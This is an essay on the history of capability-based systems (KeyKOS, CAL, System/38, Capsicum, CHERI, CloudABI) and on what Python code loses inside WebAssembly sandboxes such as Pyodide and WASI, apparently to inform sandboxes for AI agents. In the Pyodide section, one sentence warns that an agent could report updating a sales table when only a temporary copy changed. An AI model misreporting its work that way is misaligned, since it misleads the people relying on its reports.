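KeyNIX was the last of several guests. Key Logic's main business was with users of IBM's VM, a two-layer mainframe system. The lower layer, CP, gave each user a virtual machine, and people and their applications used the upper layer, CMS. Tymshare had already replaced CP with Gnosis and kept CMS on top. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Ann Hardy* (2016), Ann Hardy describes a credit-card processor that moved its transaction records to this arrangement easily because it had already been using CMS. Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues report in *Security in KeyKOS* that KeyKOS's developers also did most of their software development under CMS.

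The aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas bought Tymshare in 1984 and had little interest in Gnosis. By Ann Hardy's account, it also made plain that it didn't want a woman as a vice-president, and it encouraged her to leave with the software and its developers. She started Key Logic with them in 1985. Amdahl, which made IBM-compatible mainframes, provided money because it wanted an alternative to IBM's operating systems. Key Logic made a large sale to Sperry, later part of Unisys, and sold licences to the ANZ Bank in Australia and a company in Japan, but it had few other customers.

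Ann Hardy says that CMS applications ran at least five times faster on KeyKOS than on CP, though she mentions no particular test. Norm Hardy is more cautious in his paper, saying that KeyKOS performed as well as or better than the systems it replaced. By either account, customers could keep their software without losing speed.

She gives three main reasons why they didn't buy. The most practical was that companies are reluctant to depend on a startup for an operating system. A customer can replace an application if its small supplier fails, but everything else runs on the operating system. Key Logic tried to reassure buyers by giving them access to the source code in case the company closed. This was not enough for Sperry, so a Key Logic engineer spent about six months there teaching its staff how the system worked so that they could maintain it alone. Adopting KeyKOS took Sperry a lot of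 work even though its guest ran old programs, because the staff had to learn to maintain an unfamiliar system underneath them.

Buyers also didn't think they needed the security. Companies were moving from shared mainframes to a minicomputer for each department and then a computer on each desk, and they saw little to fear from a machine that only their own staff used. One banker told Ann Hardy that it was cheaper to charge customers a little more and cover the losses than to secure the system. She recalls that the US government's computer security evaluators gave KeyKOS the highest rating available to a system not developed under secure conditions, but this evidently didn't persuade many companies to buy it.

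A recession followed, which she dates to 1990 in the Computer History Museum interview. In the Charles Babbage Institute interview, she describes a brief period of big sales before a crash in 1989. Key Logic also caused some of its own troubles. At one point its board brought in a man to run the company and make it more successful, and he spent a million dollars in six months.

Ann Hardy does not mention, in either interview, a customer who turned KeyKOS down because it wouldn't run their programs. Her account is limited because she was recalling events from more than twenty years before, she had run the company, and these records include no buyer's account to compare with hers. Still, she did not blame people's attachment to old software, which would have been an easy way to defend a failed product.

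Incompatibility could have kept customers away without her seeing it. Key Logic sold to CMS users because it had a good guest environment for CMS. It had only a subset of MVS, the operating system on which many large companies ran their mainframes, and a company with MVS applications might never have called. KeyKOS also could not run on early minicomputers, which lacked the hardware support for paging and protected memory that it needed. KeyNIX might have opened the UNIX market, but Key Logic began work on it when sales were already falling or about to fall.

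I don't think incompatibility was a major cause of KeyKOS's decline. Key Logic had made it almost effortless for CMS users to run their old programs, but it still made only a handful of sales to them. Better guest environments would have given it more companies to approach, but those companies would have had the same doubts about a startup and the same lack of interest in security. KeyKOS's ideas outlasted Key Logic. In *Questions about KeyKOS*, Miller (2019) names EROS, CapROS, Coyotos and seL4 as KeyKOS's descendants.

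### CAL and its Scope simulator

CAL, a capability system that a group at Berkeley built between 1968 and 1971, also ran old programs in a guest environment and also failed. It ran on the Control Data 6400, a large computer whose manufacturer supplied an operating system called Scope. Most of the work on Berkeley's machine was Fortran jobs written for Scope. Lampson and Sturgis (1976) explain in *Reflections on an Operating System Design* that they wanted to run these jobs, and Scope's own compilers and utilities, unchanged.

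The CAL team put about three man-months of work into its Scope simulator, out of roughly 20 man-years for the whole project. The simulator was an ordinary user program and needed only one addition to CAL itself, a way to catch the unusual instruction that Scope programs used for system calls. A large variety of Scope programs then ran unchanged.

Even so, the university's computer center never put CAL into service, and the project ran out of money in November 1971. Lampson and Sturgis blame the number of untested ideas in the design, inexperienced managers, and their own failure to see how much work it would take to turn a kernel into a system that ordinary programmers could use. They don't mention trouble with old software.

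Capabilities themselves caused some of CAL's poor performance. The hardware had no support for switching between protected domains, so every switch was slow. A program that only read a disk file at full speed spent about half its time on small kernel operations. The designers also found no way to move lists of capabilities to disk. These lists and other objects that had to stay in fast memory took up more of it than expected. The designers had once estimated that the machine could serve 200 people doing simple interactive work, but limited memory kept CAL to about 15 users.

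A program written specially for CAL would have had these problems too, probably more than a Scope program that made less use of CAL's features, so they should not be counted as compatibility costs. Premise 2 is about the burden of old software, but a capability system can also be too slow for new software.

### How IBM moved customers to System/38

In 1978 IBM announced the System/38, a business computer with capabilities built into the machine. Rajunas and colleagues note that IBM called them "pointers". *History of IBM i* puts its sales at about 20,000 in the first five years, which makes the System/38 by far the most successful of these three systems.

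System/38 had to attract people who already owned IBM computers. *IBM System/38* (1980), a trade report, describes it as the replacement for IBM's long-lived System/3. IBM's (1978) preface to a collection of technical papers lists "efficient conversion facilities" among its laboratories' shared objectives. These facilities converted customers' programs for the new machine, whereas KeyKOS and CAL had imitated older systems. IBM's introductory manual (1981) describes separate conversion aids for System/3 batch programs, System/3 programs that used its communications software, and programs from the smaller System/34. System/38's own method was to describe data once in a shared database, but it also let programs keep describing the layout of their data internally, as they had on older machines.

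IBM made conversion easier by designing the system so that most programmers didn't have to deal with capabilities. Customers wrote in the business languages RPG or COBOL, and IBM's compilers and control program handled the underlying machine. To control access, a manager set up a profile for each user and listed the files and programs that person could use. A company could run its payroll on System/38 without anyone there knowing it was a capability system. IBM advertised it for productivity, ease of use, data integrity and reliability.

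Converting programs was still a burden for some customers. According to the encyclopedia article *IBM System/38*, the machine cost much more than a System/34 and was hard to upgrade to, and IBM tacitly admitted this by releasing the System/36, an improved System/34. This is the best support for premise 2 in the three histories, since a manufacturer doesn't lightly develop a second line of computers for people who won't move to its first. But the article treats price as equally important and has no figures that would separate its effect from that of the difficult upgrade. The article also reports that when customers later moved from the System/38 to its successor, the AS/400, many software vendors had omitted the information the new machine needed to translate their products, so customers had to buy replacements from them.

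Sales of KeyKOS and System/38 suggest that compatibility was not the main thing holding capability systems back. CMS users could move to KeyKOS with their programs unchanged, while System/34 users had to convert theirs to move to System/38, yet IBM sold thousands of times as many systems as KeyKOS did. The comparison is far from exact, because IBM was also selling a complete computer with a database that many businesses wanted. But that difference supports Ann Hardy's explanation, since IBM's customers had no reason to worry that their supplier would disappear and were buying something other than security.

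### Ambient authority inside the guest

A guest environment avoids most compatibility problems by giving old programs the ambient authority they expect. In KeyNIX, every process had its own copy of the UNIX Keeper, which held a key to the root of the UNIX file system. A program could name any file and the keeper would open it, subject only to whatever permission checks the guest imitated. The compiler that destroys the billing file BILL would therefore do the same damage in KeyNIX as on any other UNIX system.

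KeyKOS still protected everything outside the guest. A program in one company's guest couldn't reach another company's data without a key to it. This was most of what Tymshare needed, since Ford was worried about General Motors, not about its own payroll program. The protection helps less when the untrusted code is in the same guest as the data, as when pandas runs in a microVM (a present-day guest environment) that also holds the git password.

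Key Logic could have restricted programs in the guest environment more tightly. Each process had its own keeper, so a program's keeper could have held a key to one small directory instead of the root. But UNIX programs use settings, libraries and temporary files from all over the file system, and someone would have had to find out what each program needed and supply it, which is much the same work as taming a library. Key Logic instead used the separate keepers for reliability, so that a crash in one process's copy of UNIX left the others running.

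Running a program in a guest doesn't lead its author to use capabilities either. Lampson and Sturgis note that Scope programs on CAL didn't use CAL's features, because they were written for a system without those features. To give a program fewer rights, its author has to change it, and Capsicum later let UNIX developers do this one program at a time. A user who can't change a program can run it in its own guest with only the files for one job.

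## Porting programs to Capsicum, CloudABI and CHERI

A hybrid system is a conventional system with capabilities added, so that old programs and converted ones run side by side. Like a guest environment, it doesn't require anyone to convert programs at the start, and it also lets a developer convert one program and leave the rest alone. Capsicum, which extends the FreeBSD operating system, and CHERI, which extends processors, are hybrids. CloudABI also ran on ordinary kernels, but any program built for it had to give up ambient authority altogether. Capsicum's and CHERI's developers counted the lines they changed in existing programs, which provides measurements for testing premise 1, that existing software took a lot of work to run on capability systems.

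### Capability mode in Capsicum

Capsicum builds on Unix file descriptors, which are already close to capabilities. A program starts with its usual ambient authority, opens what it needs and then calls `cap_enter()` to enter capability mode. Neither it nor any program it starts can leave that mode.

```c
int in = open("sales.csv", O_RDONLY);   // works: still an ordinary Unix program
cap_enter();                            // no way back
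read(in, buf, sizeof buf);              // works: the file is already open
open("rates.csv", O_RDONLY);            // fails
```

In capability mode, the kernel refuses requests that depend on a global name, such as a file path, a process number or a network address. The program can still use the descriptors it holds. A directory descriptor lets it open files beneath that directory, so a descriptor for `/lib` allows `libc.so.7` but not `../etc/passwd`. The program can also give up some of the roughly 60 rights attached to a descriptor. For example, it can give up the ability to read what the user types at the terminal but still write to the terminal.

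After `cap_enter()`, a program gets new descriptors for outside resources only if another process passes them to it, so the programmer must work out in advance everything it will use. Before the call, the sales script from earlier would have to open its table, connect to the rates service, and load all of pandas, including modules that pandas normally loads only on first use. If the script started Git, Git would inherit capability mode and fail to find its settings, so a separate process outside that mode would have to run it.

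### What four conversions cost

In 2010 Watson, Anderson and colleagues, in *Capsicum*, reported how much code they had changed in four programs.

| Program | Lines added or changed | How the program worked beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| tcpdump, which displays network traffic | 2, or about 10 with tighter rights | Opened its input, then processed packets in a loop |
| dhclient, which obtains a network address | 2 | Already split into a privileged and an unprivileged process |
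| Chromium, a web browser | About 100, in 4.3 million | Already handled web pages in separate processes |
| gzip, which compresses files | 409, about 16% of the program | Opened and compressed files in one process |

Chromium is by far the largest program in the table, but porting it took only about a quarter as many lines of code as porting gzip. Its developers had already divided it so that a crash or an attack in one page wouldn't affect the others, and the port only involved tightening those divisions. Because gzip had no such divisions, Watson and colleagues had to separate the part that opens files from the part that compresses them, and most of the new code packs and unpacks messages between the two.

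The counts don't include the work of finding what the changes broke. After the two-line change, tcpdump could no longer turn network addresses into host names. The standard C library doesn't read its settings file until the first lookup, and by then the program was in capability mode and couldn't open the file. Watson and colleagues found the cause by tracing the program's system calls, and fixed it by sending lookups to a separate service. ADMIN Magazine's *Capsicum* describes Casper, a helper that FreeBSD later added for such cases.

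The converted gzip ran faster than the original because the team had forgotten to pass the user's chosen compression level to the new process, so it compressed with the wrong settings. The compiler gave no error because the variable existed in both processes. The two-line change to dhclient left it able to write anything to the system log and to change its record of network addresses. Closing those gaps would have taken more code.

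Capsicum's designers did all this work themselves and knew where to look when something failed, but they still called "programmability" the largest problem with their system and others like it. Dividing a program in effect turns it into a small distributed system, which is harder to write and debug.

That problem isn't specific to capabilities. For Chromium, Watson and colleagues counted 22,350 lines of sandbox code on Windows, 11,301 for one of the Linux sandboxes, and between 200 and 605 for three others. Capsicum needed the fewest lines of the six and, in the team's analysis, gave the strongest protection. The Capsicum version was a prototype, so the comparison favors Capsicum somewhat, but it is still evidence against a simple reading of premise 1. Most of the work was in dividing the program, which Chromium's developers had to do for every sandbox they used.

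### Where FreeBSD uses Capsicum, and OpenBSD's alternative

FreeBSD still includes Capsicum, and its developers have converted more programs to use it since 2010. The converted programs include dhclient, ping, tcpdump and OpenSSH's remote-login server, sshd. According to the Cambridge Computer Laboratory, the OpenSSH and dhclient conversions strengthened divisions that already existed within those programs. Most of the converted programs are fairly small tools that come with FreeBSD, and many read untrusted data from the network.

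Large programs with many outside libraries are much harder to convert, because any library may open a file at any time. Their developers would also have less reason to try, even if the conversion took only two lines of code. Capsicum doesn't benefit a program on Linux, macOS or Windows, so developers who also support those systems would have to maintain a separate sandbox for FreeBSD's comparatively few users.

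OpenBSD, a related system, has a call named `pledge` that is easier for programmers to use. A program passes it a list of promises and can no longer do anything the list leaves out, according to a talk at BSDCan, a conference for BSD developers. A program that calls `pledge("stdio rpath dns", NULL)` can still use its open files, open others for reading and look up host names. If it tries to do something else, such as start another program, the kernel kills it. The programmer doesn't have to move any calls to `open()`, and tcpdump's trouble with host names wouldn't arise, because the `dns` promise allows lookups.

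However, a promise covers a kind of operation, not a particular file. An attacker who takes over a program that has promised only to read can read every file that the user can. OpenBSD has a companion call, `unveil`, that limits a program to listed paths, but the program still refers to files by name. OpenBSD's developers have added `pledge` to most of the programs in their base system, so it is more widely used there than Capsicum is in FreeBSD. This is probably partly because they control both the kernel and those programs, and can require the programs to use it.

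### CloudABI removed global names altogether

Under Capsicum, a library that calls `open()` still compiles, and may fail only when it needs a file. Ed Schouten, a FreeBSD developer, had found Capsicum easy to use in small tools but very hard in programs with many libraries, and he decided to remove the call. In *CloudABI*, Schouten (2015) announced an alternative runtime for Unix-like systems based purely on capabilities. Its project page describes it as POSIX, the standard Unix programming interface, with capability-based security added and everything incompatible with that removed. The removals left 49 system calls.

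A program that opens a file by its full path won't build for CloudABI, because CloudABI has no function for this. *CloudABI* (2017), a developer's introduction, describes porting as fixing compiler errors until none remain. Whoever starts the finished program gives it descriptors for its files and connections. Schouten (2017), in *Whats Going on With CloudABI?*, likens this to dependency injection, which means giving a software component what it depends on instead of letting it find those things itself. Passing in descriptors also helps with testing, since a test can give a web server a fake connection.

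The compiler thus finds many of the problems that Capsicum's developers found by tracing system calls. But it reports every use of a missing function, even in features that nobody will run, and the programmer has to deal with the libraries before the program can build at all. CloudABI has no equivalent of Capsicum's two-line change to tcpdump. Python and common C and C++ libraries were later ported, but each new application could need more libraries that nobody had ported.

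CloudABI is no longer maintained. It is described in its notice as "an awesome experiment" that never gained enough traction to be sustainable, without a stated reason. Two obvious possible reasons are the porting work and the kind of hesitation Key Logic's customers felt about building on a small supplier's system, since CloudABI was a young project started by one developer.

The same notice points readers to WASI and says that CloudABI inspired its design. In both, a program gets its file descriptors from whoever starts it, as the design notes of capOS point out for WASI's first release. WASI's designers were more willing to accommodate old code, and their support library lets it open files by name. They left out `mmap`, which makes a file appear as part of the program's memory. *Why not a more traditional set of POSIX-like syscalls?* explains that Wasm's memory can't properly support it,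 but the library imitates simple uses to help people port programs. WASI still has gaps, but it can run on any operating system with a suitable Wasm runtime, while CloudABI needed kernel support.

### Recompiling for CHERI

CHERI applies capabilities to memory. C programs refer to data through pointers, which are just numbers on ordinary processors. On a CHERI processor, a pointer can be a capability that also records the bounds of the memory it may reach and what the program may do there. This turns a 64-bit pointer into 129 bits, including a tag bit that marks it as valid (Davis, 2026, *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI*). A program can narrow a capability's bounds but never widen them. If an attacker tricks the program into writing past the end of a block of memory, the processor stops it.

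Recompiling a program for CHERI doesn't change which files it can open. The compiler that destroyed the billing file BILL would still destroy it after being recompiled, because it would still open files by name with its own permission. To limit what part of a program can do, a developer has to put that part in a compartment that can use only what it is given. Nearly all published figures for porting to CHERI are for recompiling.

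Recompiling is enough for most code, but older C programs often store a pointer in an ordinary integer:

```c
long saved = (long)p;      // keeps the address, loses the bounds and the tag
char *q = (char *)saved;   // the processor won't let the program use q
```

Usually the programmer only has to replace `long` with `intptr_t`, an integer type intended to hold pointers. Porting takes more work when a program manages its own memory or generates machine code as it runs.

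The best-known measurement is by Watson, Laurie and Richardson (2021), in *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*. They compiled over six million lines of the X11 window system, the Qt libraries and the KDE desktop, and changed 2,071. Some changes only made graphics and other components optional. CHERI itself accounted for 1,584 of the changed lines, or 0.026% of the code. The work took three staff-months. The table also includes figures for the web server nginx from Jenkinson (2024), and for Chromium from a later talk by Davis (2026), also called *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI*.

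| Software | Lines changed for CHERI | Share of its code |
|---|---|---|
| 60 KDE libraries | 0 | 0% |
| Whole desktop | 1,584 | 0.026% |
| Fontconfig, a font library | 118 | 0.42% |
| nginx | 118 | 0.1% |
| Chromium without V8 | About 12,000 | 0.045% |
| V8, its JavaScript engine | About 16,000 | 0.8% |

V8 is less than a tenth of the size of the rest of Chromium but needed more changes. Jenkinson puts operating-system kernels and language runtimes, which everything else depends on, at 1–2%, the top of the scale. *CHERI Linux* (Shaw, 2025) reported that a version of the Linux kernel for CHERI changed 4,133 files and added over 115,000 lines.

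### What CHERI's line counts leave out

Some small changes took a long time to find. Watson and colleagues changed only four lines in libX11, a basic graphics library. Its code moved a block of memory and then adjusted old pointers incorrectly, which happens to work on ordinary processors. On CHERI, the program crashed long after the mistake and in a different place. The team spent a lot of time on two such faults and thought a developer new to CHERI would have needed much longer. They then extended the compiler to catch such faults earlier.

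The developers who did the porting were also unusually well qualified. Watson leads CHERI's development at Cambridge, and Richardson had written a dissertation on CHERI C and C++ and contributed to KDE. Porting the part of Qt that contains a language runtime took them about a week, because they had already ported the similar engine in Apple's WebKit, which had taken far longer.

The team could not tell how many problems remained. The programs' own test suites covered little of the code, so they tried features by hand on an emulator. One theme crashed a simple window manager, and they did not fix the crash. They excluded web browsers and office suites as too complex for the time they had. According to Davis, developers needed about 18 staff-months to bring one browser, Chromium, close to working properly. Davis points out that this is little effort compared with that of the hundred or so people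 on Chromium's security team.

Line counts also don't measure upkeep. Between two versions of Qt, its developers changed the language runtime so much that Watson and colleagues almost had to start their port again. The team reduced upkeep for other programs by sending its fixes to the original projects, which accepted nearly all of them, often because they fixed real bugs. Fixes that aren't sent back are kept as separate copies, according to the CHERI Alliance's *User space support*, and someone has to update those whenever the original changes.

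Even with these omissions, the figures are low for software not written for CHERI. CTSRD-CHERI's *Software ecosystem enablement* estimates that over 70 organisations have adapted more than 100 million lines of code and nearly 10,000 packages. Much of this work had public support. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (2021) puts the UK programme behind Morello, Arm's prototype CHERI processor, at £187 million.

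### Dividing programs into compartments

Watson and colleagues sketched on a whiteboard how someone might divide the desktop into compartments, but did not divide any of it. Their most promising candidate was Qt's image reader, which takes in a compressed picture and returns pixels, so a developer could isolate it without changing much else. They warned that dividing a program that wasn't designed for it can be disruptive, and that their proposed boundaries might not work in practice.

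They also estimated the benefit of the extra work, using 22 past vulnerabilities in supporting libraries, mostly for images. Recompiling would probably have dealt with 8, including all the critical ones, and compartments with all 22, since a crash in the image reader would no longer bring down the whole application. KDE's own vulnerabilities were more often logic errors, which memory bounds don't prevent, such as an archive program writing files where it shouldn't.

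Compartments remain less mature than memory protection. The Morello Project's *CHERI OS-feature matrix* lists one method of creating them as part of the current release of CheriBSD, the research version of FreeBSD for CHERI, and others as experimental. Davis is moving CHERI support into FreeBSD itself, aiming for version 16. Memory protection for the kernel and ordinary programs comes first in the plan, among the changes with low adoption risk. Work on compartments is planned for October 2026 to February 2027, among the changes Davis considers more disruptive.

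### CHERI hardware in 2026

Few people can buy a CHERI processor yet. Arm made Morello only as a prototype, in limited numbers. RISC-V, an open processor design that many companies use, is due to get a standard version of CHERI. In *Standardisation Status*, from April, Kurd (2026) expected ratification in the third quarter of that year. By August, RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status* page showed no vote even to freeze the specification, though members had voted on giving the CHERI group another year.

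SCI Semiconductor, a British company, is furthest along with a commercial chip. CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0* (2025) reported that the first ICENI chips were on their way back from the factory and that mass production would begin in 2026. By September the company had raised another £5 million and had orders worth over £2 million, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026). In November, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the chips as in development.

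Buyers of ICENI, a microcontroller built into equipment, typically compile all the software for a device themselves, so they don't need the chip to run existing desktop programs. Davis expects the first RISC-V chips for larger systems to be lower-end too, perhaps too slow for Chromium. CHERI may therefore reach the market first in the devices that least need compatibility with existing software.

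### Does least privilege spread?

Hybrid systems let people keep their existing software, the loss of which is the first objection to capabilities. In June 2026 Davis's version of FreeBSD started on CHERI hardware with all its ordinary programs unmodified. Owners of old software don't have to do anything, but the system's developers had to add over 100 functions that turn old programs' plain pointers into capabilities when those programs call the kernel.

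But since the old programs keep working, their developers have little reason to convert them. Conversion seems to have gone further where it requires fewer changes. Thousands of packages now compile for CHERI, which doesn't change their access to files. OpenBSD's developers widely use `pledge`, which removes some ambient authority. Capsicum, which removes nearly all of it, is used mainly in a modest number of programs. These systems differ in too many other ways for this to prove that porting effort made the difference. For instance, CHERI had generous public funding, and Capsicum never reached the most popular operating systems.

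The exceptions suggest that developers weigh the threat as well as the effort. The developers of Chromium and OpenSSH put considerable effort into dividing large, complicated programs before Capsicum existed, because attackers were certain to target them. Developers of an ordinary file utility face no such pressure. Least privilege has therefore spread mostly to programs that handle hostile input.

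Premise 1 holds only in part for these systems. Keeping old software running on a hybrid system takes almost no work, and recompiling it for CHERI usually takes little. Removing its ambient authority can take a lot of work, unless the program already opens everything it needs at the start or someone has already divided it. CheriBSD's released form of compartments may reduce that work, because it uses the linker, the tool that joins a program to its libraries, to draw boundaries between them. Developers then wouldn't have to divide the source code by hand, but someone would still have to decide which files each library may open.

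## What Python code and tools lose in WebAssembly

Capsicum and CHERI let old programs keep running alongside converted ones. A Wasm sandbox has no such fallback, because code inside it can use only the functions the host supplies. Premise 3 is that capability-based runtimes for agents impose the same kinds of compatibility costs on existing software as the earlier systems did. Python is a good test of this because agents write a lot of it and many of its most useful libraries contain compiled C, C++ or Rust.

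Python's developers support two Wasm platforms, Emscripten and WASI. Emscripten is a compiler that turns C and C++ into Wasm for browsers and other JavaScript hosts, and Pyodide is the Emscripten version of Python that people install. WASI doesn't need JavaScript and, unlike Pyodide, is a capability system.

### The sales script, line by line

The table shows what the sales script from earlier would do in both versions of Python, based on their documentation and errors users have reported. It treats each line separately, although Python would stop at the first error.

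| Lines | Pyodide | Python for WASI |
|---|---|---|
| A: `json`, `subprocess` | Both load | Both load |
| A: `HTTPSConnection` | Loads if the `ssl` module is present, otherwise `ImportError` | `ImportError`, because standard builds have no `ssl` |
| A: `pandas` | Loads once the host has installed Pyodide's build of it | `ModuleNotFoundError`, unless someone has built pandas into the interpreter |
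| B: reading the file | Works if the host has put the file in Pyodide's file system, otherwise `FileNotFoundError: [Errno 44]` | Works if the host has opened the folder |
| C: fetching the rates | Fails in a browser; the error for plain HTTP is `[Errno 26] Operation in progress` | Fails, because the program can't open a new connection |
| B: writing the file | Changes Pyodide's copy, which may disappear when Pyodide stops | Changes the real file if the host made the folder writable |
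| D: running Git | `OSError: [Errno 138] emscripten does not support processes` | `OSError`, with the message `wasi does not support processes` |

The file error comes from a forum thread, *Read csv into pandas from disk*. pandas had loaded correctly, but the user gave it a path on their own disk, and Pyodide searches its own file system instead. *Accessing files and notebooks from a kernel* explains that JupyterLite, a browser-based notebook, mounts the user's files inside Pyodide so that `pd.read_csv('file.csv')` works as usual. Writing is riskier than reading because `to_csv` raises no error when it changes only a temporary copy, so an agent could report that it had updated the sales table when the real one was unchanged.

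In *This might be more of a Pyodide question*, mcburton reported two errors when trying to load a table with pandas. An HTTPS address gave "unknown url type: https", the error Python gives when `ssl` is missing. A plain HTTP address gave "Operation in progress". According to the *Introduction* to Python's standard library, Emscripten's sockets are always non-blocking. A connection attempt therefore returns before there is a connection, and ordinary Python code treats that as a failure. Emscripten can make real connections only with extra JavaScript and a server that relays the traffic.

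A small change to the script, fetching its rates through the popular HTTP library urllib3, would probably fix this in Pyodide. Chatham mentioned in the discussion of PEP 776 that urllib3 now supports Emscripten. In a browser, the rates service would also have to allow requests from other sites' pages.

The Git line has no such easy fix. `subprocess` still loads, so a program that imports it without using it runs normally. Heimes (2022), in *gh-90473*, moved the check to the start of the call, so Python fails immediately with a clear message on both platforms.

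### Compiled code, processes and threads

pandas and NumPy, the numerical library it depends on, contain a lot of compiled code. The usual download for Linux holds instructions for an Intel or ARM processor, which a Wasm runtime can't execute. Someone has to compile the source again for Wasm.

Recompiling is often enough, because Emscripten imitates Linux closely, but Wasm is stricter than ordinary processors about how one function calls another. Python passes two arguments to some C functions that take only one or none, and many packages contain such functions. An ordinary processor ignores the extra arguments, but Wasm stops the program. According to Chatham, Python's developers first sent these calls through JavaScript, which also ignores extra arguments but is slow. Where the browser allows it, Python now checks each function's type and passes the right number of arguments. Package authors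 didn't have to change their source because the platform's developers fixed the problem once, whereas CHERI's stricter pointers required changes in every program that misused them.

Python code in WebAssembly can't start child processes, because a Wasm program runs alone in its own memory, with no operating system underneath to copy it or start another program. Emscripten doesn't support `fork()`, and standard WASI has no function for starting a program. Even if WASI had one, a script that calls Git would still need a version of Git compiled for Wasm.

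Threads are possible in Wasm, but Pyodide doesn't support them. Browsers let threads share memory only if the website sends special security headers, which guard against Spectre, a processor flaw that can leak data between programs. Emscripten's developers also warn that combining threads with libraries loaded at run time is experimental and may cause crashes. Pyodide loads packages such as pandas at run time, so its developers gave up threads to keep those packages. Code that tries to start a thread fails with "can't start new thread", according to *Known Limitations* in the documentation for panel-live, a tool for running Python examples in web pages.

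### Security gaps and platform gaps

Some of these failures are security gaps, where the host hasn't given the program the authority it needs. The rest are platform gaps, where nobody has built a part the program needs, so more authority wouldn't help.

A failure is a security gap if it would disappear once the host granted all the access it could. Otherwise, it is a platform gap. A refused path to `sales.csv` is a security gap because the script could open the file if the host allowed it. The absence of pandas from WASI and Git's failure to start are platform gaps because granting more access would fix neither.

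The historical parallel depends on whether a feature was removed on purpose or hasn't been built yet. Joe-E's designers removed `getParentFile()` on purpose, so further development would not have restored it. A missing Wasm build of pandas is more like the network support that Key Logic hadn't yet written for KeyNIX. If agents' code fails mainly because of platform gaps, more programming could prevent most of the failures without weakening the sandbox.

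Most of the script's failures are platform gaps. The failure in the B lines comes from a security restriction, and the old code works once the host changes one setting to open the folder. WASI also has a separate error code, `ENOTCAPABLE`, for requests that go beyond what the host granted, so a program can tell a missing capability from the operating system's usual "permission denied".

Networking is harder to classify as a capability cost or a platform gap. Under the first WASI release, a program can use a socket only if the host has already opened it. That was a capability design, like CloudABI's, and somebody would have to change the script to accept the host's connection. The second release lets a program open its own connections if the host grants network access. But Python's WASI build still uses the first release, so its lack of sockets is now a platform gap.

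Capabilities can't be the main reason Python code in WebAssembly lacks ordinary sockets, processes and threads, because Pyodide has no capability design and lacks them too. Capability design probably did add some time to building the platform. For example, ordinary socket calls have no place for the network handle that WASI dropped in its third release, so someone had to design and write code to supply it.

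Adding missing platform features can also require new security decisions. If Git ran in Wasm, somebody would have to decide which repository, settings, hook scripts and passwords it could use. Nobody has to decide this now because Git fails before it can use any of them. As the platforms improve, a larger share of the remaining failures will come from refused authority, making Wasm's compatibility problems more similar to those of Capsicum and Joe-E.

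### How a package gets a Wasm build

A package written only in Python needs no Wasm build, because the interpreter can run the same file everywhere. If a package has compiled parts, the developer has to produce a wheel (Python's format for ready-to-install packages) that contains Wasm code.

Until 2026, Pyodide's own maintainers produced nearly all of these. In the 2025 discussion of *PEP 783*, one maintainer counted 265 packages that the project built and tested together with Pyodide. A couple of those packages did not yet build on Python 3.13, which had come out in October 2024. Users also had to accept whichever versions the maintainers had chosen. The spreadsheet tool xlwings warns its customers that they can't freely choose their version of pandas, because the Pyodide release determines it.

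Wheels that developers built themselves could work in one Pyodide release and fail in another. Willison, a programmer who writes often about Pyodide, had a coding agent compile the database library cysqlite into a wheel. His *51 posts tagged “pyodide”* records that the wheel worked in Pyodide 0.25.1 but not in 0.27.5, because the two releases used different versions of Emscripten. A package author would have had to build a new wheel whenever Pyodide moved to an incompatible Emscripten version.

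Chatham (2025), in *PEP 783*, proposed a standard label for such wheels so that PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, could host them. Python's developers have since accepted the proposal. The final version defines a series of platforms called PyEmscripten, each tied to one compiler version. A package author now goes through roughly these steps:

1. Install the right compiler. For the platform `pyemscripten_2026_0`, this is Emscripten 5.0.3, according to Pydantic, whose data-checking library many Python programs use.
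2. Build the wheel with `pyodide-build` or with `cibuildwheel`, a tool that many projects already use for their Linux, Mac and Windows wheels.
3. Run the package's tests inside Pyodide, since code that compiles may still try to start a thread or a process.
4. Upload the wheel to PyPI with the others.

Pyodide 314.0, named after Python 3.14, can install these wheels directly. Its maintainers said in the release announcement that they had been maintaining more than 300 packages and reviewing every new one by hand, which had become a major bottleneck. Willison (2026, *Publishing WASM wheels to PyPI for use with Pyodide*) searched PyPI's records on 13 June and found 28 packages with the new label, including Pydantic's compiled core, the typesetting program typst, and onnx, a library for a common machine-learning file format. The count slightly overstates uptake because it includes a dummy test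 package, two versions of onnx, and a package Willison had just made to test the process.

Those 28 came within two months of PyPI accepting the format, so the number is a poor guide to how many authors will eventually take part. The most important packages still missing are probably PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two best-known machine-learning libraries, which panel-live lists as unavailable. An agent can analyse a sales table in Pyodide but can't train or run a model with either library.

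Pyodide has done this with little money of its own. Its page on Open Collective, a donation site, shows about $20,000 raised in total and an estimated annual budget of about $5,000. Anaconda, a company that distributes Python, has also offered machines for testing, and employers may pay for some of the developers' time. The donations are still tiny compared with the £187 million programme behind Arm's CHERI prototype. A better-funded project could probably have closed some of these gaps sooner.

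### The state of Python for WASI

Python for WASI supports far fewer packages than Pyodide, even though Python's developers give it a higher level of official support. Python 3.11 to 3.14 all use the first WASI release. *PEP 816* (Cannon, 2025) explains that the developers skipped the second release for lack of time and decided to go straight to the third.

WASI 0.3.0, the first version of that third release, came out on 11 June 2026. It mainly improves how programs wait for several things at once. A WASI 0.2 program had to run its own loop to check which operations had finished, and programs joined together couldn't coordinate their loops. In 0.3 the host runs a single loop for all of them. *WASI 0.3*, the announcement by the Bytecode Alliance, which develops many of WASI's tools, said Python support was still in progress. According to an October copy of WASI's *Languages* page, `componentize-py`,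 the tool that packages Python programs as Wasm components, still used 0.2.

Python also needs threads from WASI before its developers can turn on sockets. Cannon expected some form of threading in WASI 0.3.1. *State of WASI support for CPython* (snarky.ca, 2026) listed sockets fourth on its to-do list, after a standard label for WASI wheels. Without that label, package authors have no standard way to publish WASI builds on PyPI.

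Even with a label, WASI wheels might not work as they are with the installer `pip`, because WASI Python can't load compiled libraries at run time (Cannon, 2025, *Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs) for WASI*). For now, someone who wants pandas has to link it and its dependencies into the program beforehand. Code built with one version of the compiler kit might not link with code built with another. Python's developers avoided two recent versions of the kit because they made Python hang.

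All of these are platform gaps, and several are due to a shortage of developers. They still matter for adoption, because a customer who needs pandas this month can't use it, even if nothing in principle prevents it from being supported.

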